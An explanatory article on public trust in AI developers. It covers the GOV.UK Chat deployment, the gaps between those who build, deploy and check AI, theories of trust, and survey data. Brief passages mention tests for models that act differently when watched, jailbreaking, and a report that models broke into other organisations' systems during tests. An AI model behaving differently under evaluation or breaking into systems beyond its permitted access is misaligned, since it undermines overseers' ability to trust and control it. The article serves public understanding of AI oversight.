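# Public trust in AI developers and the gap between those who deploy AI and those who can check its safety

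## Who runs AI systems, who checks them and what trust means

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell access to them, and governments, hospitals and businesses build those models into services that ordinary people use. Public trust in AI developers is the willingness of people outside these companies to depend on the companies' products and on what the companies say about the risks. Researchers and politicians have taken up the subject because technical staff usually understand a model best, executives and officials usually decide whether to release or use it, and the public can seldom check on either group. The public's trust in the companies is also low, which may be a problem or a sensible response, depending on whether the companies deserve more trust.

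### A question about childcare

Since spring 2026, a parent in the UK who wants to know what help she can get with childcare costs has been able to ask GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the government's mobile app. It was built by the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the government's website. Shelina Hargrove, a deputy director at GDS, reports in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that the chatbot was first released, unadvertised, on 26 March and had more than 7,800 users in the weeks before its official launch in May.

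Childcare was one of the government's own examples. In *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the launch announcement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the minister in charge promised "clear, reliable information" in seconds. But according to *GOV.UK Chat*, DSIT's public record of the tool from its pilot in autumn 2025, the Government Digital Service (GDS) told people on first use that the chatbot might occasionally get things wrong, and put links to the official guidance under each answer so that they could check.

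The tool first searches a store of government guidance for passages close in meaning to the question. At the time of the pilot, GDS had divided the guidance into roughly 700,000 passages. A large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to produce more of it, then writes an answer from the closest matches. GDS built the search and added filters that block unsuitable questions and check the answers, but the language model is Claude, which the American company Anthropic trained and GDS runs on Amazon's cloud service. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reported that earlier versions used the technology behind ChatGPT. A parent using the tool has little reason to know which company's model she is depending on, or when it changes.

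Anthropic is the developer, meaning the company that trains the model. It is also a frontier developer, because its models are among the most capable. GDS is the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the system.

### The people behind the answer

The engineers and researchers who trained the model are closest to it, and can see its training data, raw test results and behaviour with its safeguards switched off. They can repair or report a fault, but someone else generally decides when to release the model. Even they have to trust a good deal that they haven't checked, since no one person runs all the tests and each team depends on the others' results.

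Anthropic's executives and board can release, delay or withdraw a model. Decision-makers are people with that kind of power, whether in a company or a ministry. They mostly see summaries. An executive can ask for the raw data, but if she can't interpret it, she has to trust the staff who explain it to her. Board members are even further removed from the data, because executives largely choose what reaches them.

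GDS staff can read the questions people ask the chatbot and the answers they get. The Director of Products and Services is responsible for the tool, and GDS can restrict it, change supplier or shut it down. GDS knows much less about the underlying model than about its own product. It does no training of its own, so it has to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened in training. The public record's entry for the model's architecture is a link to Anthropic's launch announcement.

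Before the launch, GDS also brought in the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI is an outside evaluator, meaning a person or body that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices but is not employed by the developer. AISI is outside Anthropic but belongs to the same government department as GDS. An evaluator sees only what its access allows, and can usually advise but not forbid. It also has to trust that the version it tested is the version people will use. Some evaluators now work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists a September 2026 agreement with the consultancy Accenture for such embedded evaluators.

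Regulators and Parliament are further removed from AI systems. A regulator can demand documents and penalise a breach of the law, and ministers can propose new laws, but they learn about a model largely from what developers, deployers and advisers tell them. For example, Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) reproduces a question from a member of the House of Lords, who asked what assessment the government had made of Anthropic's use of copyright works in training Claude before it awarded the GOV.UK Chat contract. A minister replied with the position of GDS, although neither she nor GDS had trained Claude.

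The parent sees an answer, some links and a warning. She can decide whether to act on the answer, but she has to trust what other people tell her about everything else.

### Evaluations, system cards and internal deployment

Most of what passes along this chain starts as a model evaluation, a structured test of what a model does. Someone writes a set of inputs, runs the model on them and scores the outputs against a standard. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how one deployer did this. The team collected sample questions with ideal answers and checked, among other things, whether each response stuck to the official guidance, got the facts right and included everything necessary. A second language model did part of the marking, and subject experts read conversation logs. Red teams, people who attack a system to find its weak points, tried to break the safeguards. Since release,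 automatic monitoring has flagged possible problems for staff to review.

All of that tests the product, while a developer's evaluations test the model itself. They might check whether it could help someone break into a computer network, or whether it behaves differently when it appears to be under test. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence about the other. GDS's filters might stop a harmful answer that the model alone would have given, but they do nothing about the same model in another product. Any evaluation also covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

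The developer usually gathers its results in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards that it publishes with the model. System cards contain safety claims, which are statements about a model's risk or safeguards that evidence could support or refute, such as "This model cannot give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon." The developer writes the card and chooses what goes into it, subject to any legal requirements.

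A developer may also use a model before any card for it exists. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before public release, to write software or run experiments, including experiments that help build the next model. In that case, no separate deployer such as GDS is involved, there are no customers to complain, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

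### Knowledge and authority

This arrangement has two separate gaps. The knowledge gap is between the people who can tell whether a system is safe and those who have to take their word for it. The authority gap is between the people who know whether the system is safe and those who have the power to act on that information. An engineer who finds that a safeguard fails cannot halt a release unless the company has given her that power. The director at GDS could withdraw the chatbot immediately but has almost no way to discover a flaw in how Anthropic trained the model.

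Distinguishing a lack of knowledge from a lack of authority is useful because a remedy for one can leave the other unchanged. AI lessons for board members or a franker system card would spread knowledge but give an evaluator no more power. A law that let a regulator block a release would provide authority, but it would do little good if the regulator could not tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

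Nobody in the chain has complete knowledge to pass on, either. GDS asked AISI to examine risks including jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a chatbot to produce something outside its intended use. AISI and those who ran a separate security check both found the tool resilient overall. DSIT recorded that they both also told GDS that no one could guarantee that every jailbreaking attempt would fail.

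### Trust and reliance

So everyone here acts partly on other people's word. This is usually called trust, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports that philosophers disagree substantially about what trust is. Much of the modern discussion goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*, in which she complained of a "strange silence" on the subject in moral philosophy and tried to distinguish trust from reliance.

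Relying on someone means counting on them to behave in a certain way, for whatever reason, while trusting them, on Baier's account, means counting on their good will towards you. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had relied on his habits and not on his good will. Baier wrote that trust can be betrayed, "or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers often left out the second, milder possibility and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal.

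People can keep relying on someone they no longer trust. Baier imagines customers who still buy from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, because they have little choice and expect the shopkeeper to protect his profits. Similarly, a person may think that Anthropic cares only about revenue and still expect it to avoid blunders that would lose it a government contract. If software has no good will, she can only rely on the chatbot, in Baier's sense, and any trust she has is in the people at GDS and Anthropic.

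Baier also proposed treating trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple, even with the best intentions, has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her. C matters a good deal for AI, because someone may trust a developer to keep her conversations private but not to judge when a model is safe to release. Asking her only whether she trusts AI companies leaves out what she would be trusting them with.

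### Three grounds for trust

The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. The last condition fits the parent well, since she can do neither. They named three grounds on which people judge another party trustworthy:

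- Ability is skill in a particular domain, and does not carry over to others. A firm may be excellent at making models more capable and mediocre at predicting how people will misuse them.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is holding to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. Consistency alone will not do. A company that always puts profit first is perfectly consistent, and most people would not credit it with integrity on that account.

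Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and too little of any one may be enough to undermine trust. An honest, well-meaning developer could still be wrong about its model. Mayer and colleagues also expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people have third-party reports but little direct experience of the other side's good will. Members of the public rarely get past this stage with AI executives.

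Mayer and colleagues built the model for one individual trusting another, so applying it to a company needs some care, because a company does not form attachments as a mentor does. The nearest corporate equivalent of benevolence is probably a willingness to make real sacrifices for people who will never be customers. More importantly, the model explains trust by *perceived* ability, benevolence and integrity, whereas trustworthiness depends on whether the developer is actually competent, honest and committed in the matter for which people trust it. A company can therefore improve how it is perceived without becoming more trustworthy.

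### Why using a product does not reveal its safety

Experience can bring people's perception of a restaurant in line with the facts, but whether it can do the same elsewhere depends on the kind of good. Economists class goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality she learns by consuming it. Phillip Nelson introduced these two classes in 1970. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that Darby and Karni's typical example is repairs. A car owner can tell that the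 car runs again after a repair, but not whether it needed the new part.

A chatbot's answer on a familiar subject is an experience good, meaning that users can judge its quality after using it. A childminder who deals with the same government form every term will soon notice if GOV.UK Chat gets it wrong, and after twenty questions she has a fair idea of how good the tool is in her line of work. But if an answer omits a scheme that a parent new to the subject qualifies for, she may never find out unless she follows the links.

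The model's safety is a credence good. It depends on how Claude responds to inputs that neither woman will ever type, including those from people who mean harm, and on how it behaves in products that give it far more freedom to act. A safe model and an unsafe one could both give a thousand correct answers about childcare, so those answers don't help the women tell which kind they are using. GDS has logs and red teams, so it knows more about the chatbot than its users do, but it is also buying a credence good because it can't check much of the underlying model.

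This gives Baier's customers less reason to rely on the shopkeeper's love of profit. Fear of losing customers gives a company a reason to avoid the faults that customers can detect. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modelled a competitive market in which customers cannot assess a service before or after buying it. They found no equilibrium without fraud, meaning that such a market cannot settle into a state where every supplier is honest. Their result concerns customers buying services and does not directly predict how AI companies will behave, since legal liability, outside evaluators and the consciences of staff may all encourage honesty. But AI safety seems a harder case than car repair in one respect, because the people harmed by a dangerous model may never have bought anything from its developer.

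### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for years that the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting the trustworthy and withholding trust from the rest. Companies and governments, however, often speak of "building trust" in AI as if more were always better. In her public talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill recalled the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and who plainly had too much trust. Too little trust also does harm. In another lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she cited parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than the disease.

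O'Neill therefore separates who is trusted from who is trustworthy. Pollsters can find out who is trusted by asking people. Finding out who is trustworthy is much harder, for what she considers a fundamental reason: untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, or the deception fails. She answers the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong by saying that they "jolly well can", since other people's trust is no substitute for evidence.

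More checking helps only up to a point. In her Reith Lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) observed that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete, and that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. AISI's tests give the parent a reason to worry less about GOV.UK Chat if she believes AISI.

In the same lectures, O'Neill warns against inferring trust from behaviour when people have no alternatives. Where they do have alternatives, she thinks their choices are a better guide than their complaints. For example, people who really mistrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water. The parent can ignore GOV.UK Chat and read the guidance herself, but she cannot opt out of the risks of a frontier model that other people use or that a developer runs internally. By O'Neill's argument, conduct in such cases is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust.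 The remaining evidence is what people say when asked, which she does not consider very reliable either.

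## What surveys show about public trust in AI developers

Surveys in 2025 and 2026 consistently found that only a minority of Americans trust AI companies, although the size of that minority depends considerably on the question. In the largest survey, YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for the Anthropic Public Record, a series that the AI developer Anthropic (2026) plans to repeat. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, compared with 20% each for the federal government and international bodies and 43% for independent experts.

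Anthropic has an obvious interest in how the public sees AI, but this result is unfavourable to its industry. With so many respondents, the margin of sampling error is only 0.6 percentage points. That margin accounts for chance in who answered, but not for differences between people who join online panels and people who don't, or for the effect of the question's wording, which Anthropic paraphrases in its announcement.

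Other polls cover related topics. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a series run with Bentley University, covers businesses that use AI. Reuters and Ipsos asked about AI companies' efforts to prevent harm, in a poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the leaders of AI companies, and Pew's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) covers the leaders of technology companies generally.

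| Survey | Date | US sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 Nov–11 Dec 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16+ | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about AI | 15% trust them |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 Feb 2026 | 5,119 adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% have little or none |
| Gallup | 2026 | Adults | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% have "a lot" or "some" |
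| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos) | Four days to 20 Sept 2026 | 1,277 adults | Worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 Sept 2026 | Adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% have a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |
| Pew Research Center | Nov 2026 | Adults | Confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% have confidence |

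### Why the figures differ

Baier's point that people trust someone with something in particular explains much of the spread. Anthropic's question is about authority, and a person could think OpenAI's engineers are capable and well-meaning but still not want the company to decide how everyone else will live with AI. The 15% therefore probably understates how many people trust AI companies to do their own work well. Pew's question on responsible development comes closer to measuring that trust, though it covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it. Gallup's respondents may have been thinking of their bank or employer, which usually deploy AI rather than develop it.

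Survey questions about leaders invite judgments of character, and people may judge a chief executive more harshly than the staff who test the models. Respondents may also be judging different things from one another. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a daily poll from 13 November 2026, asked about the leaders of major AI companies "in general", which left each respondent to decide what those leaders were to be trusted with.

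Worry also differs from distrust. The 73% who were worried in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is almost the same as Quinnipiac's 74%, but someone who trusts a company fairly well can still worry that it has done too little about a serious danger. The mention of serious harm to society may also have prompted some people to worry.

The answer scale also affects the headline figure. Quinnipiac's 24% combines the 3% who have a lot of trust in AI leaders with the 21% who have some. A respondent with "some" trust may not be far from one with "not so much", but only the first is counted in the 24%.

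Wording can even turn a negative result into a positive one. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents results from Morning Consult polls, mostly as net trust, which is the share who trust minus the share who distrust. In May 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,048 American adults whom they could trust to use AI responsibly. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government scored −28. But Morning Consult also asks people every day whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing, and ten leading AI brands averaged +8.5 in April. ChatGPT scored +18 in the United States, about twice as high as its maker, OpenAI.

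### People with no opinion

Those scores are positive partly because most Americans have no view of most AI companies. In March and April 2026, 73% answered "don't know" or "no opinion" about Anthropic, and 44% did so about OpenAI, which had been famous for more than three years. Among the rest, more people trusted each company than distrusted it.

For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 whom they trusted more to determine whether a particular model was safe. Thirty per cent chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic, the model's developer. The other 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Asked more generally who should have the final say in disputes over safety, 49% chose the government and 16% the companies, while 35% were not sure.

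Whether a pollster counts such people changes the result considerably. In the table below, the last column is arithmetic on the published shares.

| Question | No opinion | Favour the company, all adults | Favour the company, adults with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight: who can better determine whether a certain model is safe | 56% | 14% | 32% |
| Verasight: who should have the final say in safety disputes | 35% | 16% | 25% |
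| Laughlin: trust in Anthropic | 73% | 17% | 65% |
| Laughlin: trust in OpenAI | 44% | 32% | 58% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: trust in leaders of AI companies | 2% | 24% | 24% |

The share of all adults is the better guide to how many people would back Anthropic's judgement today. The share of those with an opinion is better for comparing a famous company with an obscure one, but people with opinions have probably followed the news more closely, so they can't represent everyone else, and undecided adults might divide differently if they learned more.

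Anthropic included people who answered "don't know" or skipped a question when calculating its survey percentages, so although 15% trusted AI companies, the other 85% did not necessarily distrust them. If 40% had no opinion, the 15% would be a quarter of those who did. The same caution applies to the 43% who trusted independent experts. Similarly, the 59% in Pew's February survey does not mean that the other 41% had confidence, because that group includes people who gave no answer or some other answer.

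Some polls report almost no "don't know" answers. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. According to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*, 76% distrusted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, with 35% trusting him and 65% not. Since these add up to 100%, either respondents had no "don't know" option or the pollsters left such answers out. Given how few adults have a view of Anthropic, some of the 76% were probably guessing, or judging technology bosses as a class.

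Laughlin reports that in Morning Consult's May survey, 12% agreed that the leaders of American AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60% therefore agreed with neither statement. Quinnipiac's 74% probably includes many such people, who don't accuse AI leaders of anything in particular but see no reason to trust them. They are withholding trust for lack of evidence, which is different from believing that the leaders are dishonest.

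### Whom people would put in charge

There is much more agreement that somebody should check AI companies than about who it should be. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, a research institute. Respondents rated, on a scale up to 10, how important it was that a "responsible entity" should monitor and oversee the most capable systems. About 78% gave a score of 6 or higher, and 48% gave a 10. The survey's next question was more revealing, because few people would object to oversight by a "responsible entity".

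Sargent and colleagues asked respondents who they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues interpreted as giving no opinion. When those answers are excluded, more than half of the remaining respondents chose one of the two kinds of partnership.

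Their reading is plausible, and the survey gives it some support. People who thought American leadership in AI important were more likely to choose an institution than "none of the above", which suggests that those who chose "none" were less engaged with the subject. But people who had considered every institution on the list and trusted none of them would also choose "none of the above". A separate "don't know" option would have distinguished them from people with no view. The question was also about who should run advanced AI, and people may want one body to run it and another to check it.

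The same ambiguity affects a smaller question in Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from a consultancy. When asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of 1,566 registered voters chose none of them or weren't sure. Google came first among the companies, with 10%.

Large majorities support specific checks on AI companies when pollsters propose them. Verasight found that 89% favoured making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share favoured independent review before deployment. The four published answers range from strong support to strong opposition and add up to 100%, with no undecided option, so some of that support may be shallow. Quinnipiac's result is more persuasive because its question mentioned a possible drawback. In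 that poll, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9% were opposed.

Many Americans want the government involved in regulating AI but doubt it will regulate well. In Anthropic's survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. If the two samples represent roughly the same public, at least 38% of Americans hold both views.

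That may help explain why independent experts did so well in Anthropic's survey. But "independent" is an attractive word, and respondents may have had different kinds of experts in mind, appointed and paid by different people. When young adults in the CNBC poll had to choose who should set the rules for AI, 40% preferred the federal government and 36% an independent expert body.

### Other countries

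In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, Americans were the least likely to trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which includes the survey, puts the US share at 31%, compared with an average of 54%. Singapore had the highest share, at 81%, and Great Britain was also near the bottom, at 39%.

Pew asked people in 25 countries that spring whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively, and 44% of Americans said they trusted their own. The 13-point difference may be partly due to the change in wording from "responsibly" to "effectively" and to differences in the samples and answer options.

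Trust in ChatGPT is a closer measure of trust in developers than trust in a government to regulate AI, and Laughlin's figures for it show a similar pattern across 28 countries. Net trust in spring 2026 was about +80 in Nigeria and +73 in India, but +18 in the United States, +11 in the UK and +3 in Canada.

The University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, and asked the employees among them whether they relied on AI output for decisions and felt comfortable giving AI tools the information the tools needed. About 53% trusted AI at work in this sense, compared with 40% to 48% in most North American and European countries. This measures reliance on tools, and an employee may rely on a tool without having any opinion of the company that trained it. Because the survey was online, respondents in countries such as Nigeria were also more urban and educated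 than the general population. The researchers found that the differences between countries held after they controlled for age and education, but countries may also differ in other ways, such as how readily people agree with a pollster's statement.

Britain has some of the most detailed figures on AI companies themselves. In a 2026 YouGov poll, 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of them, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. That made AI companies more unpopular than arms manufacturers (52%) and energy utilities (54%), but less unpopular than social media companies (64%). YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. An unfavourable opinion doesn't necessarily mean distrust, since a person may object to the electricity that data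 centres use and still believe what the company says about its safety tests.

### Experts, users and everyone else

People who know AI well are in some respects more favourable towards it than the public, as we would expect if distrust came from ignorance alone. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. In the results, published in 2025 and reproduced by Stanford HAI, 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Few in either group expected a positive effect on elections (11% of experts and 9% of the public).

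Experts know more about the technology, but people who are hopeful about AI are also more likely to make a career of it, and people who work in AI gain from its success. Moreover, these questions are about what AI will do, not how its developers behave. An expert can expect AI to bring great benefits for medicine and still think a particular developer is cutting corners.

About 6% of the people in Anthropic's survey used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did, but 74% of them still supported government involvement, similar to the 71% of all respondents who did.

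In Britain, the less people used AI, the more likely they were to have an unfavourable opinion of AI companies. Among daily users, 34% had an unfavourable opinion and 41% a favourable one. The unfavourable share was 52% among weekly users, 55% among less frequent users, 69% among people who had stopped using AI and 76% among those who had never used it.

A single survey can't show whether familiarity with AI makes people trust its developers more. It may do so for some, but people who dislike AI companies are also likely to avoid their products, and the 69% among former users must include people who were put off by using AI. To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or give randomly chosen people access to AI.

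Survey results for young Americans don't fit well with the theory that using AI leads people to trust it. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, twice the share among older adults. Yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In Gallup's survey, 20% of adults under 30 trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and 41% did not trust them at all.

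### Changes over time

In both 2024 and February 2026, Pew found that 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Between the two surveys, that share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The share who lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI changed even more, rising from 54% to 74% among Democrats and falling from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the surveys, which is probably a large part of the reason.

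In Gallup's repeated surveys, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, still above its level in 2023 and 2024. The drop was steeper among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, although figures for one age group are less certain than those for the whole sample. Morning Consult's average for ten AI brands also rose and then fell, from about 6 in January 2025 to 12 in October and down to 8.5 by April 2026.

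Trust in AI companies was low in 2024 and stayed low through early 2026, so the evidence doesn't show a collapse. Opinion of the technology itself has worsened more clearly. Pew surveys reported by Euronews (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2026, up from 37% in 2021. In September 2026, Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier, but that change is within the margin of error.

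Trust in ChatGPT has mostly been rising outside the English-speaking countries. Laughlin compares net trust in 15 countries in April 2025 and April 2026. It rose by 11 points in Indonesia, 10 in India and nearly 5 in France, and fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia.

### Low trust and growing use

Americans' use of AI has meanwhile grown. In Morning Consult's surveys, the share who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and kept rising after trust in the brands began to fall. NORC (2026), a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that the share of Americans who use AI daily in their personal lives grew from 15% to 21% between April and November 2025. Pew's figures for chatbot use, 33% in 2024 and 49% in 2026, are not directly comparable because Pew changed the question in between.

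AI use can grow while trust is low, partly because non-users are the most hostile to AI. But in an Economist/YouGov poll from February 2026, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all (YouGov, 2026), so at least a fifth had used it despite having little or no trust in it.

Baier's distinction between trust and reliance fits people who use AI from companies they distrust. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email can read the result before sending it, without relying on the company's good will. In Morning Consult's May survey, Americans gave themselves a net score of +16 for using AI responsibly, the highest of anyone on the list. People who believe they can catch an AI's mistakes, even if they overestimate their ability, have a reason to use it despite distrusting the company that made it. Others may use AI because their employer expects it or because it appears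 at the top of their search results.

Surveys measure only how trustworthy AI companies seem, so they can't settle whether the companies deserve the public's distrust. Respondents have some evidence, since 69% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. But presumably very few have read a system card or seen how a company handles a bad test result, and the many who have no opinion of Anthropic or OpenAI can hardly be responding to how carefully either company tests its models.

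Comparisons between companies have the same limit. In the year to April 2026, net trust in Google's Gemini rose by 6 points in the United States, while net trust in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell by 5.5 points. These figures don't show whether either company changed how it tests its models.

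## Why people distrust AI developers, and what changes their minds

People who have never read a system card can still see what an AI company lobbies for, whether it keeps its promises and what its former employees say about it. This evidence of trustworthiness is indirect, but it is the kind most people have. In recent years it has given the public some reason to doubt developers' benevolence, integrity and ability, the three grounds for trust that Mayer and colleagues named.

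### Commercial pressure and lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic need to grow very quickly. An opinion column in The Manila Times (2026) pointed out in July that both were still spending more cash than they took in. To justify valuations close to $1 trillion, they needed more users and revenue, more contracts with businesses and government agencies, and permits for new data centres. Delay is expensive for such companies, so when the evidence about a model's safety is ambiguous, their executives have a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation, even if they would never knowingly release something dangerous.

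Both companies have tried to guard against this through their legal structure. Each is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. But members of the public can't sue if the directors get the balance wrong, so they still depend on the directors' commitment.

Lobbying is a more concrete reason for distrust. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken parts of the draft AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

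None of this proves that either company puts profit first. Some bills are bad, and the people who build AI may be the first to see why. But a company with a sincere objection would make much the same arguments as one that only wanted to avoid the expense.

### Promises changed and dropped

Integrity is easier to check than benevolence, because outsiders can compare what a company says about itself with what it does. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to agree never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman replied that he had not known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The company released former staff from the agreements.

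Vox then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel equity. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so his account may well be true, but that would mean he didn't know how his company was keeping its former staff quiet.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 was more open and arguably more important. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause developing more capable models if the company lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3 removed that pledge. Anthropic mainly argued that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer paused while less careful competitors carried on. It also said that dangerous capabilities had proved harder to measure clearly than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act. The new policy commits the company to publishing safety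 roadmaps and risk reports.

The argument may be right. A company that keeps a promise it has concluded will make everyone less safe does not obviously deserve more trust. But the pledge only mattered when Anthropic had strong reasons not to pause, and competition was the most predictable of those reasons. People who relied on the pledge now have less reason to rely on the next one, even if they accept that Anthropic changed its mind honestly. In Baier's terms, they might feel let down but not betrayed.

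### What people can see of competence

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests, which suggests the companies are better at making models capable than at containing them.

Most people have more direct experience of AI products than of the companies' containment measures. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025. Five people independently labelled each post in a sample, and software then classified the rest. The most common reason for trust or distrust was personal experience of using a model, ahead of reasons such as media reports and general perceptions of the companies responsible.

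If the same is true of the wider public, people may lose more trust in a developer when its chatbot suddenly stops following instructions than when the developer breaks a promise. But people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit probably use it and have an experience to report. Their posts are also about trust in the tools, so they can't explain why people who never use AI are the most hostile to the companies that make it.

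### What dissent by insiders signals

Employees see test results and internal arguments that outsiders don't, so their criticism carries particular weight. In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have a great deal of non-public information about their systems' risks and strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

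The thirteen signatories, six of them anonymous, asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and protection for staff who go public when other channels have failed. They argued that the public might not hear about a dangerous model, but did not claim that any particular model was dangerous.

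Dissent is more convincing when the dissenter gives something up to voice it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing its non-disparagement agreement, and he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth as a result. His willingness to give up that much is good evidence that he was sincere, but a sincere person with inside knowledge can still be wrong about the future of AI.

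The resignations of 2026 also varied in how much they told outsiders. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February with a public letter that described how hard it is to let values govern actions but gave few specifics. That same week, Zoë Hitzig wrote in the New York Times that she had left OpenAI because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT would give the company a reason to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. Readers could assess her argument because it concerned incentives that anyone can see, but they had to decide how much weight to give Sharma's position and his willingness to leave.

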